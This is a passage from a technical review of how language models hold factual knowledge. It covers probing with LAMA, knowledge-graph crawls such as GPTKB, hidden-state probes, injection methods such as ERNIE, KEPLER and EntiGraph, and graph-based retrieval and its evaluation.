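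An editor could avoid the shared key by working at a later token, where the model has read both the name and the relation. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, while edits at later tokens carried over poorly to other wordings or affected other subjects. This suggests that it is best to edit the subject's record, before the relation selects from it. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, this doesn't show that the model stores its own facts there.

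## Extracting a knowledge graph from a model

Before correcting facts in a model, people have to find out which ones it gets wrong. The simplest way is to query the model and record its outputs as triples. Enough queries produce a knowledge graph that people can search like Wikidata.

### Filling in the object

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced this approach with a test called LAMA. They wrote one sentence template for each relation, so that the triple (Dante, born in, ?) became "Dante was born in ___". The model then ranked about 21,000 words for the gap. The largest part of the test uses 34,039 facts from Wikidata. The best model was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. The last column gives the score for always choosing a relation's most common object:

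| Relations | BERT-large | Most common object |
|---|---|---|
| One subject per object (2 relations) | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| Many subjects per object (23 relations) | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Many subjects and many objects (16 relations) | 24.3% | 22.0% |
| All 41 relations | 32.3% | 22.0% |

A program that extracted triples from Wikipedia sentences stating these facts scored 33.8%, even with generous help in matching names. BERT-large did about as well without looking anything up. Its wrong answers were mostly of the right type, such as EMI instead of Capitol for Joe Cocker's record label. For many-to-many relations, though, it was hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

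One objection is that a model may answer wrongly because of how the question is worded. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Obama is a ___ by profession", which is less clear than "Obama worked as a ___". According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), asking BERT the same thing in many different ways raised its scores significantly. Petroni and colleagues accept that their scores are a lower bound. They point out that a database also returns nothing if someone asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is called "works-for". But a database user can look up the correct name, and there is no equivalent list of wordings that work for a model.

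Wording seems to matter less for newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions that closely followed a Wikipedia sentence, then asked the same questions in more natural words. They found no significant difference in any model's overall results, although individual answers may still have changed.

A model can also answer correctly by guessing from the subject's name, as with the LAMA question about where the London Jazz Festival takes place. A harder version, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), leaves out questions with such clues. Petroni and colleagues also warn that BERT may only have learned which words tend to occur together. LAMA scores are therefore too low for some facts and too high for others.

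### Crawling from one entity to the next

LAMA can test only triples that someone has already collected. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, instead gave GPT-3 a single entity and let it supply the relations as well as the objects. For Alan Turing, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The program asks for other names for Turing and for relations that apply to him, such as "educated at". The prompt includes seven examples from Wikidata to show the format.
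2. It asks for other ways to express each relation.
3. It asks for the objects of each relation, such as King's College and Sherborne School. It keeps an object only if at least two wordings produce it.
4. It treats each object as a new subject and starts again.

In step 3, the prompt also shows the model that it may answer "Don't know". Five of the prompt's ten examples have this answer, and Cohen and colleagues chose those five from questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. In a test on 20 entities without the rewording steps, allowing "Don't know" raised the share of correct triples from 77.5% to 82.9% but reduced the average number of triples per entity from 12.5 to 10.2.

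On 100 other entities, a plain version without rewording or "Don't know" was right 54.6% of the time after one round and 43.4% after two. The full procedure reached 83.3% and 82.0%. Errors can build up because a wrong object becomes the subject of further questions, which is one reason Cohen and colleagues stopped after two rounds. Some of the triples used relations that Wikidata lacked, such as (Boston Celtics, championships, 17). There is no complete list of the model's knowledge, so nobody can say what share of it the crawl found.

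### GPTKB

GPTKB is a series of much larger crawls, all starting from the American engineer Vannevar Bush. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) details the first run, and *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents the latest version.

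| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 |
| 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,000 |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 |

The earlier versions identified an entity by its name alone, so they merged the city of Munich with the film *Munich* and kept "Île-de-France" separate from "Île-de-France region". Version 2.0 gives every entity a number and a short description, as Wikidata does. When GPT-5.1 produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), the program finds the five names in the graph most similar to "Munich". A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then compares their descriptions with the new triple. If the only Munich in the graph is described as "the capital of the German state of Bavaria", the film gets its own entry.

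The crawl took 70 days and reduced 2,316,275 names to 1,592,185 entities. The United States had 128 names, and 309 different entities were called "Faculty of Law". In samples of 100, 91% of the decisions to merge two different names were right, and 5% of entities still had a duplicate with a similar name. More than half of the triples end in a value such as a date or a number, which leaves 15.8 million links between entities.

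People checked 200 of the triples against web pages and found 94.5% true and 2% false. An automated check of 1,000 triples found 92.8% true, but Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *GPTKB 2.0* that this share fell to 80% when the checking model didn't see the subject's description. A triple that identifies its subject only by name can be too ambiguous to check, even if the model that generated it was describing the right entity.

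*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that version 1.5 was only 75% accurate. The newer graph is probably more accurate, but it comes from a different model and is less than half the size, so the new method may not account for all of the improvement.

### Contradictions, missing inverses and unstable names

Ghosh and colleagues name inconsistency, ambiguity and invented facts as major problems in version 1.5. Counting the triples makes some contradictions obvious. A version of the latest graph that identifies entities by name lists 365 members of the Eurozone. A version that identifies them by number lists 30, still more than the real 21, partly because the graph doesn't always separate countries from their governments.

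Extracted graphs can also lack inverse facts. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) mentions symmetry violations among the findings on version 1.5. For example, a graph might list Ben as Ann's spouse but not Ann as Ben's. This fits the reversal curse, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments on invented facts, because the model may have left Ann out of a limited list of facts about Ben. A graph database could use a rule to add the missing inverse.

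GPTKB 2.0 has 207,633 relations, even after merging names such as "locatedIn" and "isLocatedIn". Many relation names contain part of the fact. In (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), for example, the relation can't be used for distances to any other city. This is partly a problem with the format, since a distance involves two places and a number, while a triple has only a subject and an object. Wikidata's editors would agree on one way to write such facts, but the model makes up a relation name each time instead of choosing from a fixed set.

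Giordano and Razniewski measured how much the names vary between identical runs. They had GPT-4.1-mini crawl the topic of ancient Babylon ten times from the same starting point, with the temperature set to zero. The number of entities varied by only about 12%, but two runs shared, on average, only 33% of the entity names that occurred in either, and 43% of the relation names. Many of the other names differed only in wording, like "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". Well-known entities had more stable names.

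Changing the language had a larger effect. The English crawls took about three hours, but those in Italian, German and French were still running after four days. The slower crawls kept producing near-synonyms, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". In a later test by Giordano and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B listed 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish but 51,200 in English. The model might store more facts in Spanish, or it might just write longer lists.

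This makes it risky to draw conclusions from counts. Version 1.5 describes more people as female (196,000) than male (168,000), whereas version 2.0 describes fewer as female (34,000) than male (70,000). The models differ, and they may also differ in how often they state a person's gender. In version 1.5, only about 22% of people have a stated gender.

### Facts that a direct question misses

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts it fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first gave each model the passage leading to the fact. If the model could complete the passage or answer a question placed after it, they counted the fact as encoded. They then asked four questions without the passage, two from subject to object and two in reverse. They counted the fact as known only if the model answered all four correctly.

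The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. Recall also depended strongly on how widely known a fact was. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. A crawl would therefore miss many rare facts that the model can produce in a more helpful context.

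Letting the model reason in writing recovers some of these facts, even when the question needs only one fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with or without reasoning. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this score for every model and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a question into steps can't be the main explanation.

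They found two other reasons. One is that reasoning lets the model do more computation. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 27.9% with it. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%. The filler produced most of the gain on a single attempt, but it never matched real reasoning over many attempts.

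The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the right one. Without reasoning, Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement about the tenth king from the list and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. It still answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The model may have followed a chain of successors, as a program would in a graph, or it may have continued a memorised list.

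This kind of recall can also lead the model to a wrong answer when a recalled fact is false. On the same set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. Question difficulty explains part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

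A crawl with reasoning would probably find more facts, but the model might have inferred some of them while answering. Calderon and colleagues tested models designed for reasoning and found that it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that most of the additional facts would come from memory.

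### Reading a graph from hidden states

Extraction from hidden states avoids the problem of wording the answer. One approach trains a matrix $B$ to transform the last-layer vectors of entities so that neighbours in Wikidata end up close together. If $\mathbf{h}_x$ and $\mathbf{h}_y$ are the vectors for two entities, training aims for

$$\cos(B\mathbf{h}_x, B\mathbf{h}_y) \approx \text{sim}(x, y),$$

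where the target $\text{sim}(x, y)$ is high for the subject and object of a triple. The idea comes from research on grammar, where a similar transformation reveals which words in a sentence depend on each other. For Wikidata, the predicted similarities correlate with the targets, so the last layer seems to contain some information about which entities are linked.

The resulting graph has no labels or arrows, like the unlabelled geometry described earlier. Wikidata also supplies the training targets, so the method needs a test on entities left out of training.

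Linear relation operators can supply the missing labels, as in the attribute lens, but a researcher has to choose the relation in advance and find an operator that works. An operator also has no equivalent of "Don't know". The operator for "father" would still rank some token first when applied to the town of Alton, so the program would need another way to reject false triples.

### Triples in the output and in the weights

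A crawler could build a searchable graph even from the sentence table described at the beginning, which has no component for any relation, by converting its rows into triples. In GPTKB, the prompt likewise supplies the triple format, and the program that builds the graph supplies the entity numbers. An extracted graph therefore shows what a model can output as triples, which supports claim 1, but it doesn't show that the model stores triples.

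The faults in these graphs don't rule out that the model stores facts as triples either. A model could store a single link between a temple and its city and still call the temple by a different name in each crawl. Hu and colleagues attribute duplicates to models having only names and no built-in representation of entities. But GPT-5-mini can usually tell apart two entities with the same name when it has their descriptions, and the evidence on enrichment shows that models build up information about a subject beyond its name.

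It is also hard to estimate how many facts a graph has missed. Giordano and colleagues call the extracted knowledge a lower bound on what the model holds. That is reasonable for facts the model recalls, but a crawl can also collect correct guesses, such as a father's name inferred from a surname. Checking triples against the web doesn't distinguish these guesses from recalled facts.

Crawls would be more informative about storage if researchers combined them with edits. They could crawl the facts around Miles Davis, edit the model's weights to change his birthplace, and crawl again. If the model worked like a graph, only his birthplace and the facts that depend on it would change. The researchers would need several crawls before and after the edit, because two crawls of the same unedited model differ.

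## Putting a knowledge graph into a model

Knowledge injection, the reverse of extraction, adds facts from an outside source to a model. It can help when a model lacks facts about a specialist field or recent events. A knowledge graph is a convenient source because its facts are already separate and labelled.

A researcher can add the triple (Miles Davis, born in, Alton) to a model's weights through training, train an added module to hold it, or leave the model unchanged and put the fact into its input when someone asks a question. The methods from 2019 and 2020 mostly changed the model's architecture or its training objective. Later work relies more on ordinary text, either in training or in the prompt.

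### Early methods built on BERT

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, started from graph embeddings. They trained TransE on 24 million Wikidata triples, which gave each of 5 million entities a vector of 100 numbers. When a sentence mentions Miles Davis and Alton, a separate program links both names to their Wikidata entries. The upper six layers of a BERT-like model then combine the hidden state $\mathbf{w}$ at each name with the entity's vector $\mathbf{e}$:

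$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(W_t\mathbf{w} + W_e\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{b}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. To make the model use these vectors, they hid 15% of the links during training and had it choose the right entity from those in the sentence.

ERNIE receives only TransE's entity vectors and not its relation vectors, so the label "born in" never reaches the language model.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, kept the relation vectors. Their model computes an entity's vector by reading the opening section of its Wikipedia page, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

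$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KE}} = -\log\sigma(\gamma - d(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{o})) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(d(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{o}'_i) - \gamma).$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, $d(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{o}) = \lVert\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{o}\rVert$ is TransE's distance, and $\gamma$ is a margin. The first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KE}}$ moves the sum of Davis's vector and the "born in" vector closer to Alton's vector. The second term pushes that sum away from the vectors of random entities $o'_i$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual objective of filling in hidden words.

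KEPLER learned 822 relations from about 20 million triples. In a test on 7,475 entities left out of training, it ranked the right entity in its top ten 71.9% of the time. The same kind of model trained on the same general text without the graph did so 13.0% of the time. KEPLER therefore has relation operations that work on new subjects, as claim 3 requires, but only because its training objective imposes them. It may also have read some answers directly, since the opening of a person's Wikipedia page often gives the birthplace. The operations helped less with sentence completion. KEPLER beat the model without the graph on most parts of the LAMA test, but on one part it scored only 7.3% against 7.0%.

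*K-Adapter* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original model's 355 million parameters unchanged and adds an adapter with 42 million parameters, which reads the model's hidden states at three layers. The adapter trains on 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences. Given a sentence such as "Miles Davis was born in Alton" and the two names, it has to pick "born in" from 430 relations. It never has to produce "Alton", so it could learn to recognise how people express each relation without storing any of the triples.

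*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) puts triples into the model's input. It looks up the entities in a sentence and inserts the facts it finds, so "Miles Davis plays jazz" would become "Miles Davis born in Alton plays jazz". To preserve the sentence's meaning, K-BERT numbers the words as if "plays" still came directly after "Davis", and it lets only "Miles Davis" attend to the inserted words. Without this restriction on attention, K-BERT did worse than plain BERT at choosing answers to legal questions.

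All four methods improved on the models they started from or on close equivalents. The scores are F1:

| Method | Task | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | Naming the relation in a sentence (FewRel) | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| ERNIE | Naming the relation in a sentence (TACRED) | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| KEPLER | Naming the relation in a sentence (TACRED) | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| K-Adapter | Naming an entity's type (FIGER) | 77.8 | 80.4 |
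| K-BERT | Finding medical terms in records | 92.5 | 94.2 |

These tasks test how well a model understands a sentence it is given, and none of them requires the model to recall a fact.

### Whether the graph caused the gains

Extra parameters or extra training might improve a model's scores regardless of the facts. K-Adapter tested this with an adapter that had no knowledge training. It scored 77.9 on entity types, about the same as the model with no adapter. However, that adapter also had no practice at naming relations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of practice. For KEPLER, the comparison model in the table had the same extra training on general text but no triples, so that text doesn't explain the gain.

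Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran a more direct test on five methods, including ERNIE and K-BERT. They replaced the facts that matched each sentence with random facts from the same graph, or with random noise:

| Method and task | No injection | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
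| ERNIE, entity types (Open Entity) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |

If Davis's birthplace helps no more than a random fact about a chemical, the model isn't using what the triple states. Fu and colleagues suggest that the injected vectors act like noise added to the training data, which can make a model more robust. Matching facts helped more than random ones only when they used a much simpler graph, which gave each entity's type and a broader concept.

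But they changed the facts only during fine-tuning and testing. ERNIE had already gone through its main training with the right entities and may have learned something from them. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, removing the entity vectors lowered ERNIE's score on FewRel from 88.3 to 85.8, close to BERT's. That comparison didn't include random vectors, so it doesn't settle the question either. In a later test of K-BERT, reported in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2022), adding triples lowered the model's overall performance on a sentence-comparison task, and choosing the triples by hand didn't help.

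### Writing triples out as sentences

A simpler method is to turn each triple into a sentence, such as "Miles Davis was born in Alton", and train the model on these sentences. *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* (2021) calls this a common approach. The method needs no entity vectors or new layers, but one sentence per fact is rarely enough for the model to learn it.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much variety a model needs. They trained models on different versions of their 100,000 invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. These are the scores on questions about the other half:

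| Training text for each person | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five differently worded biographies, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One set of sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, facts in shuffled order | 96.6% |

The models had memorised each person's single biography but couldn't use it to answer questions, and neither could a larger model that saw every biography 1,350 times. Birth dates were a partial exception, at 33% accuracy, because they came directly after the person's name.

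Someone injecting a graph might only have to reword part of it. When some people had several differently worded biographies, the models also answered more questions correctly about people who had only one. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training text had a similar effect. The models then answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, with only one biography per person. The models seem to learn a general way of storing facts that also works for people with less text.

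### Generating text from pairs of entities

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used a graph to produce varied text from a small collection of documents. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the people, places and concepts in a document.
2. For pairs and groups of three from this list, GPT-4 writes a text about how they are related in the document.

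If the source is a biography of Miles Davis, the paragraph generated for the pair "Miles Davis" and "Illinois" might describe his birth in Alton, Illinois. The relations are described in prose, without labels from a fixed list, so the structure is looser than a set of triples.

EntiGraph turned 265 articles and short books, with 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this text and gave it 4,609 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. They also tested retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt:

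| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Not trained, with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.6% |

Training on the original articles made the model worse. Training on paraphrases of them helped much less than EntiGraph as the amount of text grew. EntiGraph alone gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval did, but that figure depends on Llama being fairly weak at using retrieved text. Retrieval found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, yet Llama still missed about 40% of them. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt and 51.3% without it.

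EntiGraph adds no information that the articles lack, so they built a simple mathematical model to explain why it helps. The model assumes that a language model memorises exactly the links it sees and infers nothing further. Each step of text generation picks two entities at random and looks for a path between them in the source's graph. If the path runs from Davis through Alton to Illinois, the new text adds a direct link from Davis to Illinois. After $t$ steps, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

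$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1 - a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $p$ is the share in the source, and $C$ depends on how many pairs have a path between them. The weights $\mu(k)$ divide these pairs into groups, and $a_k$ is the chance that one step adds a given link in group $k$. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, because more text cannot link entities that have no path between them.

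This formula fits the measured scores closely, although a sum of exponentials with adjustable weights could fit many smooth curves. If the explanation is right, GPT-4 chains facts in advance and Llama only memorises the results. EntiGraph would then work even for a model that can't chain two facts.

It isn't clear that the graph is essential, and it may be just one convenient way to make the generated text diverse. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) found that adding more paraphrases and generated questions eventually stops helping. Its own method, in which a model generates varied study material from a document, kept improving accuracy up to 4 billion words. *EmbGen* (2026) replaces the graph with groups of items whose vectors are close together, and generates questions and answers from each group. The amount of text also matters. In a test on 200 short passages, *SPA*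 (2026) got 58.2% accuracy from five generated texts per passage and a higher score from 27.

### Side effects of new facts

According to earlier research summarised in *The Future of Facts* (2026), models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and may hallucinate more afterwards. They also generalise much less well from fine-tuning than from having the same facts in the prompt, for example when a question reverses a fact.

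The kind of training text makes a difference. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarise articles from memory and had GPT-4 check each claim. When they asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles mainly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added more of the articles' important points and only a few more false claims.

One possible cause of hallucination is that new facts interfere with old ones in the MLP layers. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) fine-tuned a model on invented people while tracking its performance on people from its original training. The attention patterns barely changed, so the changes were more likely in the MLP layers. The researchers then studied the same situation in a small associative memory, where adding new pairs can disturb stored ones. They also tested replay, which mixes some old training text with the new.

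### Retrieving from a graph

Retrieval can give the model a triple without training the model on it. Plain text retrieval converts the question and every passage in a collection into vectors, then puts the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's into the prompt. For "In which state was Miles Davis born?", it might find a passage that mentions Alton but not Illinois. A program that retrieves from a graph can start at Davis, follow "born in" to Alton and "located in" to Illinois, and put both triples into the prompt.

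GraphRAG is a well-known system of this kind for collections of documents. According to *GraphMERT* (2025), a language model first extracts a graph of entities from the documents. The system then divides the graph into nested groups of closely connected entities, called communities. This should help with broad questions that can't be answered from a single passage, such as what the main themes of a collection are.

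Early evaluations favoured GraphRAG, but later ones are less favourable. The original evaluation asked a language model which of two answers was better, without giving it a correct answer for comparison. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) found that such judgements of summaries depend strongly on the order in which the judge sees the summaries. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) compared three graph methods with plain retrieval on textbooks, using a procedure designed to remove such biases, and reached "radically different" conclusions from earlier reports. According to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GraphRAG's community-based version generally does worse than plain retrieval when evaluators check answers against known facts, particularly when GraphRAG searches the whole collection.

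Graphs can still be useful for retrieval. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) recommends plain retrieval for separate facts and graphs for questions that require connecting several pieces of information. A question about Davis's birthplace needs only one fact, but a question about his birth state may require connecting two. The result also depends on which links the graph contains. If the extraction step missed the link between Alton and Illinois, a program that only follows links can't find the state.

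### Comparing the routes

The table compares what each route lets you do with a fact such as Davis's birthplace. Some entries are inferred from a method's design rather than tested directly.

| Route | Update the fact | Trace it to a source | Invert it | Chain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity vectors (ERNIE) | Retrain the vectors, and perhaps the model | To the linked entities, but not to a triple | Uncertain, because the model gets no relation vectors | Uncertain |
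| Joint training (KEPLER) | Train further | No | By subtracting the relation vector, outside normal text generation | By adding relation vectors, in principle |
| Added module (K-Adapter) | Retrain or remove the module | To the module only | Not part of its training | Not part of its training |
| Generated training text | Train on new text, which may leave traces of the old fact | No | If the text gives both orders | If the text states the result or the model writes out the steps |
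| Triples in the sentence (K-BERT) | Edit the graph | Yes | If the graph contains the inverse triple | No, because it adds only one step |
| Text retrieval | Replace the document | Yes | If the search finds the passage | If the search finds every passage needed |
| Graph retrieval | Edit the graph | Yes, if the graph records its sources | Yes | Yes |

Graph retrieval does well on all four because the graph stays outside the model. The retrieval program follows the edges, and the model only has to read the result. Its success is therefore no evidence either way about whether the model's weights contain triples.

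The other routes don't depend on stored triples either. EntiGraph improves a language model with ordinary prose, and a simple model of its gains needs only memorised links. ERNIE and K-BERT keep most of their gains when the injected facts are random. KEPLER is the exception because its objective requires a vector for each relation, but the language model need not have had such vectors before this training.

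### Looking inside a model after injection

Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, examined ERNIE and K-Adapter directly. They trained a small network to predict each entity's vector after injection from the vectors that the entity and its neighbours in the graph had before injection. They counted the triple linking Davis to Alton as integrated if the network gave Alton more than 10% of the weight in predicting Davis's new vector.

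Only about 20% to 30% of the triples passed. For K-Adapter, the share was 11% for birthplaces and less than 0.01% for dates of birth. A triple was no more likely to pass if more training sentences mentioned it. Retraining K-Adapter on only the 10% of its training text that matched integrated triples hardly changed its scores on entity types, so most of the injected facts evidently made little difference to those scores.

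The 10% threshold is arbitrary. A more serious limitation for testing the graph hypothesis is that the probe ignores the labels and directions of relations, so it can't distinguish being born in Alton from dying there. It estimates how many links can be detected in the vectors without showing whether the model represents the relations.

To study the form of injected facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a nearly linear probe to predict details such as a person's employer from hidden states at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had attached the fact to the preceding text about the person's birth and education. When the model had seen five varied biographies per person, the probe was nearly perfect immediately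 after the person's name.

So the training text can determine whether claim 2 is true of a fact. Training on varied text puts the object into the subject's representation, which explains why the model can then answer questions that mention only the name. The order of the text can also affect which entity a fact is linked to. In these biographies, a person's employer determined the city where they worked, and if the employer came first, the model tended to link the city to the company instead of the person. A graph might store this as "works for" followed by "located in", but the probe doesn't show that the model has either relation as an operator.

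Other researchers have moved weights or vectors between models and modules. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) copies selected weight matrices from a fine-tuned model into the original model while the original processes particular words. This can show whether the model needs the new weights at the subject's name, at the end of the prompt, or at both. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) tried to give a model new facts without changing its weights. When the researchers added vectors for a fact to the hidden states, the model did not use them. A trained injection module worked for every fact in its training data but for no others. The method that worked supplied the facts through the attention layers. The two failures suggest that a model has no ready-made place where a program can insert a triple, though the vectors may have been in the wrong format.

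The clearest evidence that models represent relations after training on a graph still comes from Kim and colleagues' work on invented families, in which the successful models had a RESCAL matrix for each relation. In similar tests on injected facts, researchers could control how often each subject and object appear together in training, which could show whether linear operators depend on frequent repetition.
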